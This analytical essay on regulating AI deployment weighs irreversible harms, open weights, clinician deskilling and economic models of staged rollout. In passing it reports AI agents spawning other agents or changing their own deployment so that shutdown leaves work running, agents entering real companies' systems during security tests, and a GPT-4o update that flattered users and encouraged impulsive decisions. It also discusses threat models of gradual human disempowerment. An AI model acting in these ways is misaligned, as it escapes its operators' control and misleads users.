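Few supporters would allow everything. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis and want any highly consequential use to be regulated, preferably by the agencies that already oversee each sector. Thierer trusts those agencies less. He criticises the FDA's 2013 order that the genetic testing company 23andMe stop marketing health information, though he sees a better case for caution about human cloning and genetic experiments.

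Narayanan offers a more specific limit in his lecture *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He argues that, for now, an AI agent can be general-purpose, do high-stakes work or run automatically, but only two of the three at once. His team tested models released over about two years and found that their accuracy rose sharply, while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here includes giving consistent results, coping with small changes, recognising mistakes and failing in ways that people can repair.

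Setting drug doses is always high-stakes. Under this rule, a general-purpose model could propose doses only if a doctor stayed in charge, while software built only for warfarin dosing might be allowed to set doses itself.

Under Narayanan and Kapoor's version, the dosing agent would have to meet the ordinary rules for medical devices. Any hospital could then use it, without a cap on patient numbers or proof that it doses better than the pharmacists. Doctors would approve the doses, hospitals would report serious bleeds, and the threat of malpractice suits would discourage carelessness. Thierer's default, applied strictly, would let hospitals start using the agent before a regulator had reviewed it and leave the courts to deal with injuries.

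Liability works fairly well for individual injuries here, because the hospital records each dose and can usually afford to compensate one family. It works much less well against a national shortage of pharmacists, which a software update couldn't fix either.

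## Which harms from AI cannot be undone

Deploying AI first and correcting it later doesn't work for harms that people can't correct. These harms are physical, informational or social. Physical harm destroys something that nobody can restore, such as a patient's life. Human extinction would be the extreme case, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Informational harm comes from releasing something that nobody can take back, such as a model's weights or a method for making a weapon. Social harm is reversible in principle, but the repair would cost too much or require too many people to act together. A country that had stopped training pharmacists could start again, but it would need teachers, students and several years.

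Withdrawing a technology does not necessarily undo the harm it caused. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recalls that Thomas Midgley invented both leaded petrol and Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. Governments eventually banned them, so even these very widespread technologies proved reversible, but the bans did not help people whom lead had already poisoned.

### What an agent has already done

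A chatbot's bad answer does damage only if somebody acts on it, but an agent acts by itself, so its mistake may be complete before anyone sees it. If the dosing agent orders too much warfarin, the error can go from trivial to irreversible in a few days. At first, a nurse can cancel the order. Once the patient has swallowed the tablets, doctors can usually counteract them with vitamin K, provided that a blood test reveals the problem in time. If the patient bleeds into the brain, much of the damage is permanent.

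Toh and Jain argue that autonomy multiplies the consequences of any single malfunction. At the top of their autonomy scale, an agent can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment. Switching off the original agent might then leave some of its work running.

A wrong dose can kill, but it is much less certain how often AI agents will make such errors, and a low error rate in one agent is weak evidence that another's will be low. Agents sometimes act well outside the limits their operators intended. In 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had entered real companies' systems during security tests.

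### Published weights

A developer that hosts a model has several ways to respond when something goes wrong. Toh and Jain list monitoring use, limiting each user's requests, investigating abuse, cutting off users, improving the safeguards and withdrawing the model. Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer can do none of this with that copy. Whoever has it can retrain it, combine it with other models, remove its safeguards, build it into an agent and pass it on, and the developer may never find out.

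Each of those people can publish a new version, which others can then modify. Public repositories already hold millions of models, and Toh and Jain note that a substantial share of them descend from a fairly small number of originals. If a developer discovered a dangerous ability in its model a year after publication, it could issue a warning but would have no list of the people who had the model or its modified versions.

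Hosted models are not perfectly safe either. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the protections from a closed model through the service that lets customers retrain it. But the provider of a hosted model can detect this and revoke access. It can do neither once someone steals the weights, so keeping them private preserves control only as long as the developer's security holds.

Publishing a model's weights is the most certain kind of irreversibility discussed here, because people can easily copy the files, but how much harm results is far less certain. A US government report concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act later. That finding is now two years old and concerned much weaker models. A published model can also become less dangerous without being recalled.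 For example, a model that is good at finding flaws in a particular program becomes less useful to criminals once the program's maintainers have fixed them.

The benefits of open weights are just as permanent. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to examine a release carefully beforehand, but it doesn't by itself show that the release is a mistake.

### Doctors who lose practice

The best-known evidence that AI can erode skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients tend to prevent more cancers, so hospitals use this detection rate to judge quality.

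Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began at the end of 2021 to use AI to highlight possible growths. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had AI help. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they had been in practice for an average of almost 28 years.

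Working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before they began using AI and in 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With AI help, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was below their earlier unaided rate, though chance could explain that difference.

If the decline is real, it also weakens some of the evidence that AI helps. A trial comparing detection with and without AI after it was introduced would have appeared to show AI raising the rate from 22.4% to 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit in this way, because the same doctors treated both groups and may have performed below their usual standard without AI.

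There are good reasons to doubt the result. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may simply have been tired or rushed. The number rose mainly because Poland's screening programme was suspended in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

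Some of the study's own figures also support this interpretation. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which would happen if their early results had been partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, found per examination hardly changed. But the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, and the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

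A later Norwegian trial tested more directly whether the loss lasts. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

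| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors showed a statistically significant improvement while using AI, and it did not clearly last. Neither group showed a significant loss of skill afterwards. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

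The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a small lasting loss of skill. After the experienced doctors stopped using AI, their odds of finding a growth were an estimated 7% lower than at the start, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. In Poland, the adjusted odds fell by 31%. If the two measures are comparable, a lasting loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely, but one a third as large is quite possible.

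Other evidence is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who trained without it, but the study included only six people.

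A more basic objection is that some skill loss may be harmless. In a response also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish a doctor who wrongly trusts the AI from one who practises a task less because a reliable tool has taken it over. The second doctor might spend the time saved examining parts of the bowel that are hard to see. They think practising less becomes unsafe only when a hospital does not preserve the skills it would need if the AI failed. The Polish researchers replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter.

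For individual doctors, the loss of skill is unproven and probably reversible with practice, because these doctors learned to find adenomas long before they used AI and could fall back on that training. The loss would be harder to reverse across the whole profession if a generation of doctors never learned to work unaided. They would have no such training to fall back on, and the people able to teach them would gradually retire.

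### When the old way of working disappears

An institution can come to depend on AI even if none of its staff lose any skill. A hospital that has dismissed its pharmacists may also have redesigned its records around the agent and signed a long contract with the developer. To go back, the hospital would have to hire pharmacists, rebuild its records and perhaps pay to end the contract, all while still treating patients.

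Human skills can start to disappear before the AI meant to replace them works. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and companies stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace. Students might avoid pharmacy because they have heard that AI agents will take over, and hospitals might offer fewer training places for the same reason. The resulting shortage would then force hospitals to use the agents, whether or not they were any good.

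One hospital can't solve this. If it paid to train new pharmacists, other hospitals could hire them away, so each hospital would prefer that somebody else paid. A government could fund the training, but new pharmacists would still take years to qualify.

Collingridge's dilemma also applies to the design of AI itself. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, warns that developers may have gone too far with one AI architecture to switch easily to a safer one. Gans cites nuclear power, where early choices followed military needs instead of safety or efficiency and shaped later development. Gans suggests continuing to fund research on other architectures while one dominates the market.

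Most of this evidence comes from older technologies, and some of it, such as the bans on leaded petrol, doesn't support the fear. Gans's model assumes that some AI adoption is irreversible but doesn't explain why. The mechanism is plausible and economists know it well, but nobody can say with much confidence which uses of AI will be hard to give up.

### Gradual loss of human control

Kulveit and colleagues apply the idea of dependence to a whole society. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human work. A government that treats its citizens too badly loses taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI did most of the work, the government could manage without them.

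People would then lose influence in several ways at once. Workers couldn't threaten to strike if AI could replace them. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters, much as some oil-rich states do now. Companies that profited from automation could spend the money lobbying for more of it. All this could happen without any AI system seizing power or disobeying anyone.

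The argument for irreversibility is that people would lose the means to regain control. People without economic leverage can still protest, but Kulveit and colleagues think police equipped with AI could stop protests before they began. Using one institution to repair another can also backfire. If a government taxed AI profits and distributed the money, citizens would have an income but would depend on the government for it.

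A society can depend on AI without having permanently lost control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence with no realistic way of ever regaining it. A country where AI drafts every law would not meet this definition if its parliament could still reject the drafts and have people write new ones. The country might meet it if nobody could understand the laws any more, even if parliament still voted on them.

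The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that everyone would lose control. People would still own the companies and data centres, so they would receive the income from AI, and governments could tax it. The leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies could also ask truthful AI systems to warn them of the danger, and would be few enough to coordinate. The essay expects that either a small elite will hold power or misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe, and guesses that either outcome is about ten times as likely as well-aligned AI disempowering everyone. It adds that handing decisions to an aligned AI could be good for people, since human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent.

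The essay argues that a gradual harm leaves time to respond, because people would see the problem develop, understand it better than anyone can today and have powerful AI to help them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, reaches a similar conclusion from sociology. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, so their society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In Jedlička's view, people would organise, governments would differ and the fear of losing control might itself cause major conflict. Trends could then stall or reverse, though Jedlička also lists lock-in among the forces involved.

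These replies make an unnoticed slide towards total disempowerment seem less likely. They give less reason to think people could reverse it, because noticing a problem helps only those who still have the power to fix it. If a small elite kept control while everyone else lost it, most people would be in much the same position as if AI had taken over. Whether people could reverse the slide depends mainly on whether enough of them would want to use their leverage before they lost it.

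There is little direct evidence on irreversible loss of control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how real chatbot use can disempower people, suggests that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well. That would be a step towards losing control, but it is also a prediction. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track measures such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the complexity of laws. Until such measures exist, the case for irreversible loss of control rests mainly on reasoning and historical comparison.

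### Designing for reversibility

Whether a deployment can be reversed depends partly on how people set it up. Gans argues that governments should look for ways to make AI adoption more reversible by changing institutions and infrastructure, and compares this to insurance. The hospital has at least four options for the dosing agent.

- It can keep the old process running for some patients, so that the pharmacists stay in practice and the hospital has a current standard of comparison.
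- It can log every dose and the data behind it. A log reverses nothing by itself, but it helps staff notice an error sooner and find everyone affected.
- It can allow rollback, by keeping the previous version of the software and holding each new order for an hour before it takes effect. The delay gives a pharmacist time to cancel a mistake that nobody could undo later.
- It can retain enough trained staff to take over all the work, and keep training new ones.

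A simplified version of Gans's model gives a sense of what this is worth. Suppose that the hospital gains $1 million a year if the agent works, loses $2 million a year if it is harmful, and learns which is true after one year. The chance of harm is 40%. If the hospital can then switch the agent off, the average value over two years is:

0.6 × $2 million − 0.4 × $2 million = $0.4 million

If it can't, the harm continues for the second year:

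0.6 × $2 million − 0.4 × $4 million = −$0.4 million

The agent is worth deploying in the first hospital but not in the second. The first could spend up to $400,000 on keeping the deployment reversible and still do better than it would without the agent. Croy objected to Collingridge that such a calculation depends on predicting how bad the mistakes will be, but a rough prediction is enough to tell whether two spare pharmacists are worth paying for.

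Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate checks on how well doctors do with and without it. But in the Polish study, doctors worked without AI in almost half of their examinations after it was introduced, and their unaided detection rate still seemed to fall. If that result is right, regular practice isn't enough to prevent this decline, and the separate checks matter more.

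Hospitals also have a financial reason to give up reversibility. Spare pharmacists look like waste in every year that the agent works, and a hospital that dismisses them will have lower costs than one that keeps them. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that the more value a safeguard sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. A regulator that wants hospitals to remain able to work without the agent would therefore have to make this a condition of using it.

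A developer can't recall a model's weights once they are published, so it has to decide whether to restrict access before then. It can host the model for a year first and publish the weights later. Sometimes people can also prepare for an informational harm in advance. Gans worries that AI could produce huge numbers of convincing forgeries of historical documents, and suggests that libraries put tamper-proof time stamps on their digital records now. Forgers could still produce fakes, but couldn't give them old time stamps.

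### A test for irreversibility

Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, and a sceptic can turn this into an objection. Nobody can unsend a letter, and delay also causes permanent losses, so irreversibility alone would count against limiting AI as well as against deploying it.

The objection defeats any rule that treats irreversibility as a yes-or-no question. It is more useful to estimate how large the loss would be, what it would cost to reverse and how long people would take to detect it. A harm is irreversible in practice if, by the time people are likely to notice it, reversing it would cost more than the loss that could still be prevented. Such a harm justifies a strict limit only if the loss is also large.

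Timing matters because the cost of reversal can rise before anyone notices the problem. Suppose that returning dosing decisions to humans would prevent $500 million of further harm across a country. In the first year it might cost $50 million, since the dismissed pharmacists would still be looking for work. After ten years it might cost $2 billion, because the country would have to rebuild its pharmacy schools. The country would go back if it noticed the problem in the first year, but probably not if it took ten years to notice.

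| Harm | Size of loss | Cost of reversal | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clumsy letter from an agent | Trivial | A second letter | Days |
| A fatal overdose | One life, or many if the error repeats | Impossible | Hours to weeks |
| Published weights | Depends on what the model can do | Impossible | Possibly years |
| A doctor's lost practice | Some missed growths | Probably low | Months, if the hospital checks |
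| A profession that stops training | Worse care across a country | High, and rising each year | Years |
| Loss of human control | Possibly everything | Possibly beyond anyone's means | Unknown |

Irreversibility is no reason to limit AI use in the case of the letter, even though nobody can unsend it. Regular checks are a better response to the doctor's lost practice than a ban. Model weights need the closest examination before release, because harm can be detected very late and publication cannot be reversed. Early monitoring helps most with the loss of a profession, since the same problem may be easy to fix at first and hopeless ten years later.

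Of the three, people are most likely to misjudge the difficulty of reversal, because those who estimate it often want the deployment. A hospital can measure it by switching the dosing agent off for a week, with the developer on call, and seeing whether the pharmacists can cope. The test would also give the hospital some idea of what to expect if it lost the agent without warning. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, warned that a cyberattack could suddenly take such support away.

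## Whether society learns more by waiting or by deploying

How soon people notice a harm depends partly on where the evidence comes from. In learning by waiting, they discover a technology's dangers over time without using it more widely, from experiments and a few early users' reports. In learning by deploying, they discover the dangers through real use, and wider use reveals them sooner. If people can learn enough by waiting, a regulator can keep the dosing agent out of most hospitals for two years and then make a much better decision. But the regulator will know no more after two years if people can learn only from real use, and patients will have missed any benefits of the agent in the meantime.

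Economists have modelled both learning by waiting and learning by deploying since 2023. Their advice ranges from decades of caution to immediate full use. Most of the difference comes from what they assume about how people learn and whether people can stop using the technology once they have started.

### When time reveals the danger

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024; first circulated in 2023) models learning by waiting. The model economy has many sectors, such as medicine, banking and schools. Each sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, but at first nobody knows whether it will. If it does, the sectors that adopted it try to switch back. Some can't, and they suffer damage from then on. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools,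 which might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that the chatbots harmed learning.

Each year without a disaster makes people in the model less worried. If µ is the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is, then:

rate of change of µ = −λµ(1 − µ)

Suppose µ starts at 20% and λ is 5%, so that a disaster would take 20 years on average. µ falls to about 13% after ten years without a disaster, 8% after 20 and 3% after 40.

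A sector should adopt the new technology once the extra output it would gain now is greater than the expected loss from getting stuck with it:

αQₙ − Qₒ > µλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

Qₒ and Qₙ are the quality of the old and new technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector, so the left side is the immediate gain. On the right, µλ is the yearly chance of a disaster and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the loss to a stuck sector, which gives up everything the old technology would have produced and suffers damage, δ, beyond what the new technology produces. Dividing by the discount rate ρ minus a growth rate g converts a growing yearly amount into a present value.

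If a sector can always switch back, η is zero and the right side is also zero. The sector should then adopt the new technology as soon as it is better, however likely a disaster is. The case for waiting in this model therefore depends entirely on irreversibility.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with a 20% initial chance of disaster. This is twice the median risk of an existential catastrophe in a survey of AI experts, because they also include lesser harms. They assume that half the sectors using the new technology couldn't switch back, and that yearly damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. The best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

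### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

In the model, people should wait longer to adopt a better technology, partly because damage rises with capability. An AI system that writes better also writes better disinformation, so if a sector cannot stop using a fast-improving technology, the damage it suffers also grows faster.

The other reason is that delay costs relatively little when most of the benefit lies in the future. If output starts at $1 a year and grows at 2.6%, it is worth about $71 today, and missing the first year loses 1.4% of the total. At 3.8% growth it is worth $500, and missing the first year loses only 0.2%. By the same calculation, permanent damage that starts at $1 a year is seven times as costly at the higher growth rate.

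This result does not hold for every sector. Acemoglu and Lensman find that sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output should adopt a faster-growing technology sooner. Even in their main example, their formula implies that the least dangerous sector should adopt the faster technology after about nine years and the slower one after about 18. Only the more dangerous sectors should wait longer for the faster technology than for the slower one.

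The 60-year figure also depends heavily on the discount rate, which is only 0.2 percentage points above the faster technology's growth rate. If the discount rate were 5% and nothing else changed, full adoption would take about 32 years for the faster technology and 36 for the slower one. The faster technology would then reach full adoption first, so the paradox would no longer apply to that date. Economists often disagree about discount rates by more than one percentage point, so the model is much better support for gradual adoption than for any particular number of decades.

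### Firms that adopt too fast

A firm deciding when to adopt uses the same formula but counts only the damage it would bear itself. For example, a social media company might profit from disinformation that does great harm to a democracy. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, a firm that would do damage worth four times its output counts only half of that damage. In that case, the last firms would adopt the faster technology after about 40 years instead of almost 60.

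Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. If the sectors most dangerous to society are the safest for the firms in them, those sectors will adopt first. A tax on all use of the new technology would delay everyone but couldn't change the order. A separate tax for each sector could change it, but the government would need to know how much damage each sector might do and how much of that damage firms already take into account.

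Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a simpler rule, which they call a regulatory sandbox. Sectors below a chosen level of potential damage may adopt the technology whenever they like, and those above it must wait until a set date. They prove that whenever firms bear less than the full damage, some rule of this kind does better than leaving them alone. They see this as support for the EU's approach of regulating high-risk uses more strictly, and they think regulators should update the rules as they learn.

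In the model, the date works only because knowledge grows simply as time passes. If a regulator kept AI out of drug dosing until 2030 and nobody studied drug dosing in the meantime, the date would arrive without any new evidence. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They acknowledge that early adoption might also teach people something, but leave that for later research.

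### When only use reveals the danger

Gans replied with a model in which people learn nothing without deployment. In the first of two periods, a planner chooses a scale x between zero and full use. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this by the end of the period equals x, so using it at half scale gives a 50% chance of finding out. If nobody finds any harm, the planner becomes more confident that the technology is safe and chooses a scale for the second period.

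Let b be the benefit of full use for one period, d the harm if the technology is harmful, µ the chance that it is, and β the discount factor, which reduces the value of the second period. If deployment is permanent and the planner expands to full use when no harm appears, the expected value is:

value = (x + β)(b − µd) + βµ(d − b)x(1 − x)

The first part is what the planner would expect without learning anything. The second part is the gain from learning. With probability µx the planner discovers a harm, and can then avoid extending it to the remaining 1 − x of the country. A very small first step therefore teaches little, while a very large one leaves little to protect. The best scale is:

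x = 1/2 + (b − µd)/(2βµ(d − b))

If the formula gives more than 1, the planner should choose full use. If even the best scale has a negative expected value, the planner should not deploy at all.

When people can stop using the technology, a discovery protects the whole country, so the factor (1 − x) disappears. Once the first period is large enough that an absence of bad news justifies continuing, the value increases steadily with x. The best choice is therefore either full use or none.

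Suppose the dosing agent would bring benefits worth $1 billion per period if every hospital used it, but would also do $5 billion of harm if it is dangerous. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best first-period scales are as follows.

| Chance that the agent is harmful | If deployment is permanent | If it is reversible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full |
| 15% | 73% | Full |
| 20% | 50% | Full |
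| 22% | 44% | Full |
| 30% | None | Full |
| 40% | None | None |

At a 20% chance of harm, the expected benefit and harm cancel out, so using the agent everywhere at once is worth nothing on average. Starting at half scale is worth $180 million. There is a 10% chance that the agent is harmful and the country finds out, in which case the hospitals that can't go back cause a net loss of $2 billion in the second period. In the other 90% of cases no harm appears, the chance of harm falls to about 11%, and expanding to every hospital gains $444 million on average. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes are worth $200 million, or $180 million after discounting.

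If the agent has a 30% chance of being harmful and deployment is reversible, full use loses $500 million on average in the first period. But the planner then knows for certain whether the agent is harmful and keeps it only if it is safe. This is worth $630 million after discounting, more than the initial loss. The cutoff above which the agent should not be deployed is about a 32% chance of harm if deployment is reversible and 23% if it is permanent. At the permanent cutoff, the best scale of deployment drops from about 41% to zero. A formula in a 2024 draft of Gans's paper would put the reversible cutoff at about 46%, but deploying at that probability produces a loss under the model's own objective.

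If deployment is permanent, the chance to learn makes an optimistic planner more cautious and a pessimistic one more willing to deploy. A planner who couldn't learn would deploy fully at 15% and not at all at 22%. With learning, the planner holds back about a quarter of the hospitals at 15% and tries the agent in nearly half of them at 22%.

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of a paper it published, concludes that there is no reason to delay deployment if people can assess harms only through real use. In the paper's model, this holds only if deployment is reversible and the chance of harm is not too high. If that chance were 15%, a planner who couldn't reverse the deployment would still have reason to hold back.

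### How much a small trial can teach

The argument for large first steps depends on the assumption in Gans's model that the chance of discovering harm increases in proportion to scale, so a trial in 1% of hospitals has only a 1% chance of revealing a dangerous agent. This is far too pessimistic for many harms. If the agent seriously injures one patient in a thousand, a few thousand doses will probably reveal the problem, however many hospitals the country has.

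*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) presents a model in which the first users of a system provide more information than later ones, and beyond a certain number, extra users provide none. In this model, a regulator who is very unsure about a system's harm to other people should test it on a limited group first. If the expected harm is small, the regulator should allow full release at once.

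Changing this assumption greatly changes the numerical example. Suppose a trial in 1% of hospitals would certainly reveal whether the agent is harmful. At a 30% chance of harm, the trial costs $5 million on average in the first period, and every hospital then adopts the agent if it is safe. This plan is worth about $625 million if hospitals can stop using the agent and $614 million if they can't. Immediate full use is worth $130 million in the first case and loses money in the second. The small trial is better in both cases, although people still learn only by deploying the agent.

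Gans's advice is closer to this than one would expect from the model. In an opinion piece, Gans recommended more small-scale experiments instead of a pause. Small experiments work less well for harms that appear only at scale, such as a national shortage of pharmacists, and Gans's original assumption fits those harms better.

Guerreiro and colleagues also explain why developers may not run the right trials themselves. Developers bear little of the harm to other people and tend to be more optimistic about it. So some will release a system to everyone when society would benefit from a trial, and others will include too many people in a trial. Making developers pay for the harm they cause doesn't fully solve this, because optimistic developers don't expect to pay much. The regulator could adjust a tax for developers' optimism, but they would then have a reason to misreport what they believe.

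Their preferred policy has two steps. The regulator first either allows a full release or requires a trial. After a trial, it decides whether to allow wider release or withdraw the system. This works even if the regulator doesn't know the developer's beliefs, but it assumes that both of them can see the results of the trial.

### A limit on speed

People learn about most technologies through both time and use. Suppose, in Gans's example, that deployment is permanent, the chance of harm is 20%, and outside research would reveal a quarter of harmful systems during the first period even if nobody used them. The best first step then falls from deploying in half the hospitals to deploying in a third. If research would reveal half of them, it is best to wait the whole period before deploying.

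Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) built a more general model of both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a firm decides how quickly to scale up a technology, and it may know more about the dangers than the regulator. The firm also gains more than the rest of society if the technology is good, or suffers less if it is bad. Since the regulator can't know in advance what the firm will learn, Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that does best in the worst case.

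They find that an adjustable speed limit does. At each date, the regulator uses the evidence it has to decide how widely it would deploy the technology if the choice were its own, and forbids the firm to go further. Below the limit, the firm decides freely and pays no extra tax. In the earlier example with a 20% chance of harm and no outside research, the limit would start at half the hospitals, then rise to all of them if no harm appeared and stay at half otherwise.

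If the firm knows no more than the regulator, it will probably deploy up to the limit, as the regulator would have chosen anyway, but if it knows more, it may go slower. Because the firm is always keener on the technology than society is, any news that makes it hold back would worry society at least as much. The firm's private knowledge can therefore lead to extra caution but never to more deployment than the regulator thinks wise.

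A tax doesn't give the same protection as a hard cap, for reasons explained in *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024). If a month passes without a disaster, a firm may become just optimistic enough to pay the tax and continue, even though the regulator would stop on the same evidence. This can happen month after month until the technology is far too widespread. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism and show that it can lead to unlimited losses, which a hard cap prevents.

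Regulators may also be tempted to change a rule later. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology can take only a limited number of levels, the adjustable speed limit is the only rule that both has the best worst-case guarantee and never gives a regulator reason to replace it. A firm therefore gains nothing by speeding up or slowing down to influence the next rule.

Several assumptions limit how far this result applies to AI.

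- The regulator has to observe how far the firm has scaled the technology, and be able to enforce an absolute cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open how to do this, who should decide and where the limits should be.
- The firm can never reduce the scale once it has increased it. A hospital that can switch off the dosing agent within a week has less need of a cap.
- The technology is either good at every scale or bad at every scale. The dosing agent might instead help patients in 50 hospitals and do harm in 5,000, once the country stopped training pharmacists.
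- A rule that is best in the worst case may be too strict on average, especially if firms are more careful than the regulator fears.

Koh and Sanguanmoo don't think their result shows that governments should already have slowed AI down. With hindsight, they think the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause was premature, because more powerful systems have since done no significant harm and have taught people a great deal. This is a reasonable argument for learning by deploying. But the lack of significant harm so far would also make a firm weakly optimistic, so it is better evidence about the systems people have already used than about much stronger ones.

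### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released and quickly withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o, a model it ran in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update, rolled out over 24 and 25 April, made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. The model not only flattered users but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

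By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The case seems to support Gans, since wide use revealed a harm within days and the company could reverse the release. But OpenAI had some evidence beforehand. Several expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's researchers had also discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, although no release check tested for it.

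OpenAI released the update because its automated tests looked good and a small group of users liked it. But people often like flattery. The update also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable. A larger trial that measured only whether users were pleased would have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

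The release was also much larger than it needed to be. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. Releasing the update to 1% of them, or 5 million people, would probably have revealed the problem if staff had looked at the right feedback. Restoring the old model did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, and in some cases let volunteers try a model first. It also concluded that real use helps find subtle problems that tests miss.

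Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview before any general release and found its main danger, which was its skill at attacking software. Anthropic then restricted the release. Guerreiro and colleagues cite this as an example of the limited trial in their model, and say many people had thought it implausible that a firm would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society.

The two dangers differ in how much they depend on people. A tester can give a model a program to see whether it can break in, and the result will be much the same outside the laboratory. Whether flattery harms people depends on who they are, what they ask and how they react over weeks. Gans similarly argues that tests before release work well for drugs and buildings, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology, as students might once a chatbot can do their homework.

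Epic's sepsis software is an intermediate case. It did much worse in hospitals than in internal tests, but a careful study in a few hospitals would probably have revealed the problem before wide use.

These cases don't show how often each kind of learning works, because a harm that a developer fixes before release rarely makes the news, while one that reaches millions of people usually does. The cases do suggest that a single system can need both kinds. Tests can show whether the dosing agent ignores a known drug interaction, but only months of real use will show whether doctors stop reading its proposals.

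### Rivals

The models discussed so far leave out competition. A developer that waits to learn about a danger may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. If the danger comes from the most advanced system anyone has built, the developer's restraint may not reduce it.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose research might cause a disaster that ends both their businesses. If another month of research would raise a firm's future profits by 3% but carry a 2% risk of disaster, the firm will continue whatever its rival does. If the risk is 4%, it would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too. When each firm can immediately see the other stop, and each knows that the other is rational, both stop by the time the risk outweighs the gain. When each finds out slowly enough that the other has stopped, both may continue until the disaster happens, and they always do if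 trust is also low.

Some AI leaders have described their own position similarly. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

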